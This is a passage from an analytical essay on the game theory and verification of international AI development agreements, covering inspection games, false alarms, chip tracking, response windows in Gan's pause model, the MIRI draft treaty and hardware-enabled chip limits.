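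Lowering the stakes makes things worse in this example. If losing costs 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard accepts the deal however far behind it is, but the leader no longer fears the race enough to share. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without a deal, but if they are worth a great deal, both states race whatever the gap.

The deal does not always need reliable monitoring. Stafford and Trager also consider a laggard that can do research in secret, and find that it sometimes still prefers not to, mainly when transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are likely or damaging. In other cases it cheats, and a leader that expects this never agrees to share.

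Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). By the end of 1966, the American and Soviet governments had agreed on the core of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade objected to giving up the option for nothing, so the superpowers added a promise to share civilian nuclear technology. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. The treaty cannot be the whole explanation, because many of the states that could build weapons but have not also had the protection of a nuclear ally. Stafford and Trager also acknowledge that some studies find countries more likely to seek the bomb after receiving civilian nuclear help.

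For AI, the deal's largest limitation is that the leader keeps developing. The laggard has to accept that its rival will reach transformative AI first, which a government that fears domination may refuse to do whatever it is offered. If the danger is that any developer might lose control of its system, the leader could still do so. The knowledge that the laggard receives may also bring it closer to the systems it has promised not to build. Finally, the gap between the United States and China may already be too small for such a deal, since the laggard in Stafford and Trager's example prefers to race when it is close behind. According to the piece in The Brussels Times, China's government sees little reason to accept a ceiling while its developers are catching up and it is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States.

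### The MIRI draft and countries that refuse

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines penalties, benefits and force. The American and Chinese governments would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, which could admit other states later. Members would move their AI chips into monitored facilities. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the coalition would have to approve and monitor any run between 10²² and 10²⁴.

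The main defence against outsiders is control of chips. Nvidia and other American companies design most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest details. Three companies in South Korea and the United States dominate the market for the fast memory these chips need. MIRI's team argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, no other country could produce the best hardware, and outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. This seems right for the first years, but the team accepts that years of research outside the coalition might eventually reduce the need for chips so far that the coalition loses its advantage.

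Other clauses would require members to bar their citizens and companies from funding, teaching or assisting banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved abroad to continue such research would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer work, which would make them more expensive for an outsider to hire.

If an outsider still came close to building superintelligence, members would impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable its hardware. A state that left the agreement would have to help neutralise its own computing centres over 12 months, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards. It would therefore gain little by leaving, and the agreement would no longer be voluntary in Barrett's sense. But a government may hesitate to join an agreement it cannot really leave, and one that has decided to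 race will not dismantle its data centres first.

MIRI's team gives North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with states that pursue a dangerous technology. North Korea is an awkward example because it left the NPT, endured severe sanctions and built nuclear weapons anyway. The world has lived with that failure, but the team believes that a single reckless superintelligence project could cancel out everyone else's caution. If so, enforcement only as good as the NPT's would not be enough. Force is a realistic threat only against weaker states, so the plan depends on both the United States and China joining at the start. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to follow those two, but concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

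### Pax Silica and the case for starting small

The US government has meanwhile built a club without China. In December 2025, officials from the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel launched Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains. Those six countries signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, along with Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to VOA, the signatories will work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and protect the ports, power supplies and networks that the industry needs. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed, although TSMC is based in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands.

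Pax Silica has some of the tools of a club, since its members could give one another preferential access to chips and withhold them from non-members. But VOA does not report any limit on what members may build. A country gains by being a trusted partner of the United States, whether or not its developers show any restraint. The group might help enforce an AI agreement in the future, but for now it does nothing to reduce free-riding on safety.

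Mao Ning, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, said of the declaration that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. The ministry had already dismissed as fearmongering a September proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow AI development. His proposal also called for tighter export controls to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". Whatever its other motives, China has little incentive to join a slowdown designed to preserve a rival's lead. In July 2026 it also set up its own alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which centres on open-source models and developing countries. Competing clubs weaken each other's penalties because a country shut out of one can turn to the other.

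There is still a good case for starting small. Two governments can agree on terms and later change them more easily than 50 can. MIRI's team expects monitoring to cost most in the early years, and large founding members could pay for much of it before smaller countries join. The NPT also began as a draft between two rivals, though they had to offer other countries something before it could gain more members.

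However, a small agreement will not grow just because it exists. When Nordhaus started his model with the industrialised countries that took on emission targets at Kyoto, and set no tariff on countries that stayed out, the group collapsed in every run. An AI agreement between the United States and China would need penalties and benefits for third countries from the start, while the two still had a couple of years' lead.

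## Detection and false alarms

Tariffs, chip bans and the threat of a race deter a government only if it expects the others to catch it cheating. In the repeated game, the others always discover cheating eventually, but in reality they might never discover a secret training run, or might discover it too late to respond.

### How likely detection has to be

Go back to a single decision between two parties. Complying gives a party C. If it breaks the rule, the other party finds out in time with probability p and starts racing, which leaves the violator with R. Otherwise the violator gets T. Complying is at least as good when

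C ≥ pR + (1 − p)T, or p ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With Gan's values of 3.2, 2.5 and 1.0, this comes to 32%, the same figure as the minimum δ in the repeated game.

Monitors could therefore miss two breaches in three and still deter this government. A leader who sees no danger in AI would be harder to deter. With the payoffs of 4.2, 2.8 and 2.2 worked out earlier, that leader complies only if p is at least 70%. Deterrence also depends on the violator's own estimate of p, so excellent satellites will not deter a government whose engineers wrongly assure it that nobody will notice.

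Monitoring that deters a rational party may still fail to prevent a breach. At a p of 32%, a government with Gan's payoffs has no reason to cheat, but one that cheats anyway gets away with it 68% of the time. It might cheat because it misjudges the odds, or because an agency or developer acts without its approval. In Gan's model, cutting the violator's chance of success to 10% takes six times as much monitoring as deterrence does. Neither country would pay for that much at the monitoring cost Gan assumes. The most they would pay for catches a breach within 12 months about 49% of the time, which leaves a lot of risk if one successful breakout could be catastrophic.

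### What false alarms cost

Gan assumes that every finding is true. In practice, inspectors may mistake an innocent data centre for a secret one, or a clerical error for a hidden training run. Let q be the chance that they wrongly find a complying party in breach, and suppose that this also starts a race. Complying then gives (1 − q)C + qR, and the condition becomes

(1 − q)(C − R) ≥ (1 − p)(T − R).

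A false-alarm probability (q) of 10% raises the required detection probability (p) from 32% to 39%. If inspectors can wrongly accuse either party, each with a probability of 10%, the agreement survives only 81% of the time when both comply, and the required p rises to 45%. If the same risk recurs every year, two compliant parties have a 35% chance of going five years without a false alarm.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they reduce the reward for honesty. With these payoffs, each extra percentage point in the false-alarm rate q raises the required detection rate p by about 0.7 points. Inspectors who accept weaker evidence as proof will catch more violators, but they improve deterrence only if p rises by at least that much for each point added to q. Accusing parties at random deters no one, because p then equals q.

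A second difficulty is that a government might not act on an alarm. Suppose it sees a 5% chance that its rival is cheating, and that p is 39% and q is 10%. In 1,000 such situations, the 50 cheating rivals would set off about 20 alarms and the 950 honest ones would set off 95, so an alarm means only a 17% chance that the rival is cheating. Racing gives the government a payoff of 1.0, while waiting gives it 2.5 if the rival is honest and 0.6 if it is cheating, so racing is better only if the government is at least 79% sure that the rival is cheating. It would therefore ignore the alarm, and a rival that expected this would not be deterred. For a single alarm to justify racing, with p still at 39%, q would have to be about 0.5%.

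A follow-up inspection can solve much of the false-alarm problem. If a wrongly accused party loses 0.15 clearing its name, instead of 1.5 in a race, the required p falls from 39% to under 33%. But the follow-up also gives a real violator more time.

### The inspection game

So far p has been a fixed number, but somebody has to decide whether to inspect. Game theorists began to study this problem seriously in the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on inspections. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, sets out the basic model. In the version below, the inspector is the other party to the agreement. An inspection costs it 0.04 and always discovers a breach in time. The inspector's payoff comes first:

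| | Other party keeps the rule | Other party breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspects** | 2.46, 2.5 | 0.96, 1.0 |
| **Does not inspect** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |

In the only equilibrium, the inspector and the other party both choose at random. If the other party always complies, the inspector gains nothing by inspecting. If the inspector never inspects, the other party cheats, and inspecting becomes worthwhile again. The inspector has to inspect 32% of the time to make the other party indifferent between complying and cheating. Inspecting lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.04, and uncovering a breach raises it by 0.4, the difference between R and S. The other party therefore has to cheat 0.04/0.4, or 10%, of the time to make the inspector indifferent too.

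This rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs. If extra sanctions lower a caught violator's payoff from 1.0 to 0, the inspector needs to inspect only 22% of the time, but the other party still cheats 10% of the time. Harsher punishment therefore saves money on inspections without reducing violations. Halving the cost of an inspection lowers the cheating rate to 5%. Making an undetected breach worse for the inspector also lowers it. If S is −1 instead of 0.6, the rate falls to 2%, because an inspector with that much to lose would start inspecting if cheating were any more common.

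Avenhaus uses ticket inspection on Munich's public transport as an everyday example. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. In the model, passengers dodge the fare at a rate equal to the cost of a check divided by the fine, so fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. A higher fine reduces fare-dodging here only because the transport company keeps the money, which gives it more reason to check.

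The 10% comes from assuming that the inspector decides each time whether an inspection is worthwhile, and is not a forecast. If the inspector can instead commit publicly to inspecting slightly more than 32% of the time, the other party does better by always complying. Avenhaus calls this inspector leadership and shows that it also helps with false alarms. Without such a commitment, the risk of making a false accusation deters an inspector that expects honesty, just as the cost of an inspection does. Once inspections are certain to happen, full compliance is an equilibrium again. This is a good argument for a permanent AI inspectorate with its own budget and a fixed programme of visits. If each government had to decide every year whether checking was worth the money and the diplomatic friction, it would be tempted to stop after a few quiet years.

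### Punishing honest parties

Edward Green and Robert Porter studied noisy evidence in a 1984 model of cartels, *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* describes their model as one of two highly influential models of cartel stability. Firms in the model are never certain about demand and see only the market price, a noisy public signal. When the price drops, a member may have cheated by producing too much, or customers may have bought less. Whenever the drop is large enough, the firms compete for a set time and then return to the cartel.

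In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every price war punishes firms that have done nothing wrong, and they all know it. They have to start one anyway, because cheating would go unpunished if they excused every bad month. Since the signal is public, each firm expects the others to compete and does best by competing too. This avoids the problem of the government that ignores a weak alarm, as long as the parties do not talk one another out of the punishment.

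The same logic can be applied to an AI agreement with Gan's payoffs per period and δ at 0.9. Suppose that a public alarm goes off 10% of the time when both parties comply, and more often if one of them cheats:

| Chance of an alarm after a breach | Shortest race that deters | Share of periods that honest parties spend racing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 period | 9% | 2.38 |
| 50% | 2 periods | 17% | 2.28 |
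| 30% | 4 periods | 29% | 2.15 |
| 20% | 35 periods | 78% | 1.80 |

Even with mediocre evidence, the parties can sustain an agreement that is much better than a permanent race, which has a payoff of 1.0. But when a breach is only twice as likely as compliance to set off the alarm, they spend most of their time punishing each other over false alarms. The table's figures also hold only if the parties can stop a race on schedule, which is easier for firms in a price war than for governments developing AI.

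People in experiments cope with heavy noise better than this theory predicts. In *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009), participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a public signal of varying reliability. Their payoffs fell as the noise increased. They earned less than the theoretical maximum when there was little noise, but more than the maximum when there was a lot.

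Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), introduced another kind of noise, in which a player's actual move sometimes differed from the intended one. Participants cooperated substantially more when the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium. In those games, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate for a first defection, and many were also forgiving, returning to cooperation after a punishment. FORRT's page on the paper records one replication, which was successful.

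*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared perfect information, noisy public signals and noisy private signals. Participants sustained cooperation in all three cases, and their strategies were more lenient when the signals were noisy. The case with private signals is perhaps closest to an AI agreement, where much of the evidence would come from each government's own intelligence agencies.

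Leniency makes sense when evidence is weak. Consider a monitoring system with a 10% false-alarm rate and a 50% chance of catching a breach in each period. Waiting for two alarms in a row lowers the false-alarm rate to 1% and the chance of catching a two-period breach to 25%, so a double alarm is much stronger evidence than a single one. But waiting also gives the violator two periods' head start, which might be decisive in a contest over AI.

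### Finding chips and data centres

For AI, p and q would depend on what outsiders can see of a developer's chips, buildings, electricity use, staff and records. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide inspectors' work into checking that parties use their declared computing power as they say and checking that nobody has a large amount of undeclared computing power.

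*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that governments could track new AI chips, because so few factories make them, and could control chips at known sites, if necessary by cutting the power. Undeclared computing power is the harder problem, because chips that companies have already bought are more difficult to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It also identified the data centres that house 15% of the total, though it looked only for the biggest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Some of those chips could be deliberately hidden, but the gap alone is not evidence that any are.

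Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. One automated method found every site in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites are harder to identify because they use the same kinds of cooling as hotels and offices, and they are also harder to identify from electricity records. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect sites below 10 megawatts, but that threshold comes from a single study of sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

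Whether this is good enough depends on where the parties set the limit. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second and might achieve 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate:

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |

Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations. A violator would need a very large site to exceed that limit in a useful amount of time, and satellites have a fair chance of finding such a site. The MIRI draft sets its limit at 10²⁴ operations. A site with 1,000 chips could exceed that within a month, and satellites would probably miss it. The draft therefore relies on tracking chips and would monitor groups of more than 16 H100s. If the parties lower a limit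 to keep up with more efficient training, the probability of detection, p, also falls.

Small sites also cause more false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. If inspectors screened 20,000 of them with a method that wrongly flagged 1%, they would have to visit 200 compliant sites.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which is one of the conditions under which arms control has worked. That seems plausible for an enormous project in purpose-built data centres, but less so if a developer uses the same chips to train new systems and serve customers.

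### Checking declared work

At a declared site, inspectors could start with simple methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that they could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Most of the other methods they examine need years of research first. The table combines their judgements with those of Baker and colleagues and of Koopmanschap and Barten:

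| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Could start now | Covers only known sites |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Feasible while production is concentrated | Misses chips already sold |
| Satellite images and power records | Available now | Unreliable for small sites |
| Re-running samples of declared training | Needs research | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
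| Devices that record network traffic or power use | Needs research | Vulnerable to tampering until thoroughly tested |
| Security features inside chips | Basic versions exist | Each side must trust the chips' makers |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Nearly ready | Depends on how loyal the staff are |
| National intelligence | Available now | Hard to prove a finding to others |

To check training records, inspectors would compare the work a data centre reports with the work its chips could have done. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes one H100 chip about 700,000 hours. In a data centre with 10,000 of these chips, that is 10% of a month's capacity but less than 1% of a year's. To rule out a forbidden run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the year's capacity, and ordinary breakdowns and idle time might take up more than the remaining share.

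A newer proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would record a digital fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work produced exactly that traffic. This avoids having to trust the chips but does not address undeclared sites.

Staff are the most useful source on secret work, because they may know about it wherever it takes place. Suppose that 500 people know about a violation and each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is 39%, which is also the level needed for deterrence when q is 10%. With 50 people, it is only 5%. The number of staff matters because AI research may not need many people or machines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes such research as harder to detect than past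 weapons programmes, since chips and data centres are the only inputs that take up much physical space and research needs relatively few chips. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, which they would not in a country where informers go to prison.

Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent layers of verification: chip features, network devices, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each layer caught a breach 10% of the time, the six together would catch 47%. But false alarms also accumulate. If each layer has a 2% false-alarm rate, the combined rate is 11%. The agreement then needs a detection probability of 40%, so it holds. At 5% per layer, the combined rate is 27% and the agreement needs a detection probability of 50%, so it fails. More layers help only if each is fairly reliable or can be used to check the others' alarms.

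*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judges that governments cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They would have to install special hardware in the data centres and build a facility that both sides trust. The report rates verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited in five years. The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reportedly reached would therefore be especially hard to check. Even the methods that are ready now require governments to admit inspectors to sites that hold military and commercial secrets.

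### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, took effect in 1975 without any provision for inspections. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government helped draft the treaty and then broke it with a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation set up in the early 1970s.

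In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government voiced its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them, and some Western scientists found the official story plausible. Firm evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992. In 1994, Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the facility on the same day.

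The US government also seems to have raised a false alarm. In 1981 it accused the Soviet Union of supplying poisons made from fungi for use in Laos and Cambodia, where witnesses had described a "yellow rain". Scientists examined samples of the substance and found that it was mostly bee droppings.

The same government was probably right about one accusation and wrong about the other, and without inspectors, outsiders could not easily tell which was right. The case also suggests caution about relying on whistleblowers. The programme had an enormous staff, but no insider gave the West a detailed account until more than 14 years after the treaty came into force.

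### CFC-11 from eastern China

Manufacturers used CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required countries to end nearly all production by 2010, and emissions should then have declined as old foam and refrigerators leaked less of the gas. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012 (*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*). Before concluding that someone was probably making the gas again, they had to consider innocent explanations, such as changes in air circulation and faster demolition of old buildings.

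A year later, in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They left much of the rest unexplained, partly because few monitoring stations are close enough to other possible sources. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and by 2019 emissions from the region had returned to roughly their level before 2013.

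Scientists detected this violation without entering Chinese factories, because the gas drifted across borders and anyone with the right instruments could measure it. Several teams could check the evidence, so it was hard to dismiss as a hostile government's claim. Finding the source still took about six years. That delay did limited damage to the ozone layer, but a similar delay could be far too long for AI. A training run also releases nothing that a station in another country could measure, so an AI agreement would have to rely on inspectors, chip records and informants.

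## How much time there is to answer a violation

Evidence from inspectors, chip records or informants deters a violator only if it arrives while the other parties can still respond. This response window runs from the start of a violation until a response can no longer undo the violator's advantage. In that time, inspectors have to find the violation, and the other parties have to decide what it means and act. If the window is eight months and a paused developer needs two months to restart its training runs, inspectors have six months, and even a correct finding in month seven would come too late to deter anyone.

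Arms control officials have long distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a violation matters and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan cites a 1989 US government assessment that made this distinction when considering how to verify START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Gan's paper tries to measure how much time there would be to answer a violation of a pause in AI development, and finds that this time shrinks during the pause even if both sides comply.

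### How a follower catches up

In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer.

If the gap is set at 100 points when the leader stops, the follower at first gains 10.6 points a month from diffusion and 2.4 from its own research, so diffusion accounts for 81% of its progress. When the gap is down to 50 points, diffusion adds only 5.3 points a month. As the gap nears zero, the follower has almost nothing left to copy and has to rely on its own research.

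If own research runs at a constant speed a, and diffusion closes a share k of the gap G each month, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + kG/a) / k.

With these figures, the follower needs about 16 months to catch up with a leader that halts. In Gan's full simulation it needs 12, because extra computing power and better models speed up its research as it catches up. Both times are much longer than the leader's original six-month lead.

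The time to answer a violation shrinks during the pause because computing power keeps growing. Neither country trains more capable systems, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating at month 24 therefore begins by gaining almost 10 points a month from its own research, compared with 2.4 if it had cheated at the start of the pause. The gap is still 100 points, but the follower now closes it in 5.74 months.

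A comparison of only the two countries' best systems would show no change over those two years. The time available to answer a violation would stop shrinking if the agreement also froze the number of chips, but that would place much greater demands on the companies that make and use them.

### What inspectors have to achieve, and what they cost

Suppose that monitoring produces a finding against a cheating party at random, m times a month on average. The chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is

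p = 1 − exp(−mw).

With Gan's payoffs, deterrence needs a p of at least 32%, as worked out in the previous section. In terms of m, that means

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w = 0.383/w.

For a window of 12 months, the detection rate m has to be at least 0.032 per month. That is quite light monitoring, since a cheat would go undetected for about 31 months on average. But at month 24, inspectors working at the same rate would have only a 17% chance of finding a new breach in time.

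Closer monitoring costs more, and Gan sets the cost to each country at 27m. The agreement is worth C − R, or 1.5, more to each country than an open race, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. Cooperation is possible only if the least monitoring that deters a violation is no more than this limit. The two are equal when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Least m that deters | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than a race (1.0)? |
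|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The time available to answer a violation falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, so the two governments can sustain the pause until then. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but they would cost more than the agreement is worth.

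A treaty that fixes one standard of detection for its whole life would have a similar problem. A requirement that inspectors find any breach within a year would be good enough on the first day. At month 12, inspectors could find a breach ten months after it occurred and still meet the standard, but the violator would have caught up more than a month before they found it.

### What moves the date

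Month 18.9 depends on many inputs, and Gan varies most of them one at a time:

| Change to the basic example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
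| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Leader expects 55% of the control, follower 45% | 10.8 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |
| Equal rivals, where a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, where a six-month lead is decisive | Never possible |

(The model stops at month 31.8 of a 36-month pause, because a breach after that could not succeed before the pause ends anyway.)

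Each month that the leader takes to restart shortens the window by a month. The window begins at 12 months and has to be at least 6.89, so a delay of more than 5.1 months makes the agreement impossible from the first day. A government could shorten the delay by keeping its research teams together and its training plans ready, though its rival might see these preparations as the start of a breakout.

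More safety research by the follower can make the agreement last longer without changing how quickly the follower catches up. In the basic example, the follower does half as much safety research as the leader. Gan simulates a treaty that commits the follower to match the leader, and finds that this cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the payoffs raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes breaking out less tempting and both countries willing to pay more for inspectors, so the agreement lasts more than six months longer. Even if verifying the safety research raised the price of monitoring by a quarter, the agreement would still last longer than without the commitment.

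The results are worse for closer rivals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader makes most of its progress through its own research, which does not slow down as the gap closes. It would make up a six-month lag in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the two could at least begin an agreement.

When rivals are equally capable, whichever one cheats is immediately ahead, so catch-up time is no longer a useful measure. Gan instead considers how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead requires the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement can last about a year.

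The time available to answer a violation of an American and Chinese pause depends heavily on how Chinese developers have been keeping up. If they mostly build on American work, the United States could discover a breach late and still respond, but it would have much less time if they would do nearly as well alone. The 81% share for diffusion does not settle this, because Gan derived it from a forecasting group's assumptions about the lag and the catch-up time rather than measuring it.

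The leader can also give itself more time to respond. If it guarded its research and model weights well enough to halve diffusion, the follower's catch-up time at the start would rise from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, perhaps through chip controls, would raise it to 13.5. Better security is probably easier to combine with a treaty, since a rival has less reason to see it as an attack.

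### How far to trust the result

The theory behind the clock seems sound. If a violator's means of catching up keep growing, its rivals have less and less time to respond. But the date deserves little confidence, because it comes from a single preprint with illustrative payoffs and an invented price for monitoring. The preprint's game has only two states, which each decide once per review. It assumes that every finding is true, but false alarms would bring the date forward. It also treats being overtaken during the pause as losing, although in Gan's simulation the leader still wins the longer race after the follower has passed it.

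Even enough monitoring does not guarantee cooperation, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium. Monitoring in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. With the minimum monitoring that deters cheating, a government gains nothing by cheating on a partner that complies but loses by complying if the partner cheats, so it should comply only if it is certain that its partner will. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring that the two governments would pay for lowers the required confidence to about 36%, but it costs them everything they gain from the agreement.

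In Gan's high-risk scenario, the leader fears a race too much to restart before month 6.1, so no amount of monitoring can deter a breach until then, even though the agreement needs a deterrent from its first day. Cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

Lower risks cause the opposite problem. If a race carries a 28% risk of catastrophe, the threat to restart is credible immediately, but the agreement is worth so little to the two governments that they would pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1. Halving the price of monitoring extends this to month 5.3. A long pause therefore seems possible only if the governments fear a race enough to pay for monitoring, but not so much that they would refuse to race if the other side cheated.

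### Plan A

Gan presents the model as a test of a proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), which the group calls Plan A because it is their recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race. Without their intervention, developers would have built superintelligence in 2030. The governments let development continue slowly under joint rules, pause it in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

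Both sides declare their computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers may train systems only at audited sites and must publish their research. Each country regulates its own companies, with no global regulator, and the agreement later expands to include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. The plan rejects a complete and permanent pause, partly on the expectation that any such agreement would eventually collapse into a race.

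A five-year pause is more than three years longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's basic example. But in that example, a violator can secretly use its whole research programme, which Plan A is designed to prevent. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Plan A, reports that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare.

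If a covert project had only 1% of the follower's chips, its research would run at about a tenth of the normal speed. Under Gan's other assumptions, at the start of the pause it would need about two years to catch up, and that time would not fall to 6.89 months until almost the end of the fifth year. The pause could then last, provided inspectors could rule out forbidden work at the declared sites, which is hard when a violator needs only a small part of a site's capacity.

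Plan A also proposes making the growth in computing power reversible. If the agreement broke down, each side could destroy the chips that the other had installed since it began. They might use remote kill switches, or attack data centres that had been built in third countries to make such an attack less likely to start a war, for instance American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. This would address the cause of the shrinking window for a response. However, it would not eliminate models that a violator had already trained, and each government would have to trust its rival not to use a kill switch without cause.

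Publishing research, as the plan proposes, makes secret work less valuable because rivals already know most of what a covert project would use. But it also makes it easier for a follower to copy the leader, which could shorten the time available to answer a violation. This risk seems acceptable under the plan because it relies on control of chips, not secrecy, to limit what a violator can do.

### Limits built into chips

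Inspectors might have less to do if AI chips blocked forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe chips with a security processor inside a tamper-resistant casing. An agreement could use the processor only to report each chip's activity, or it could also load every chip with common rules, such as one that blocks training a model above a certain size until it has passed safety tests. Chips would accept new rules only if all or most of the member governments had cryptographically signed them.

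The main attraction of an agreement to make only restricted chips is that the other governments would have time to react if one left. An agreement based only on reporting could collapse in a day, but a government leaving this one would have to start making unrestricted chips again, and no country has a complete supply chain of its own for the most advanced ones.

Aarne and Petrie nevertheless conclude that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable, because under a locking scheme, a state that secretly unlocked its chips would face rivals whose chips were still locked. The violator could even keep its rivals' chips locked by refusing to sign the update that would release them. Some governments might reject the locking scheme because of that possibility.

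Gan's model does not include such chips, but it can roughly illustrate the trade-off. If a violator has to unlock its chips one by one and manages only a tenth of them, its research slows enough to add about 20 months to the life of the agreement. If its rivals then need five months to unlock their own chips, that delay cancels nearly all of the benefit, and cooperation ends around month 20, close to when it ended without the locks. If the violator instead finds a software flaw that unlocks all its chips at once, the rivals face the same delay with nothing to offset it, and the agreement fails within the first month.

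Aarne and Petrie think locks would be the better choice in one case, where a state could win or do catastrophic damage by breaking the rules for a few hours. Even an immediate response would then be too late, so prevention would be the only defence. In April 2025 they did not find this scenario particularly plausible.

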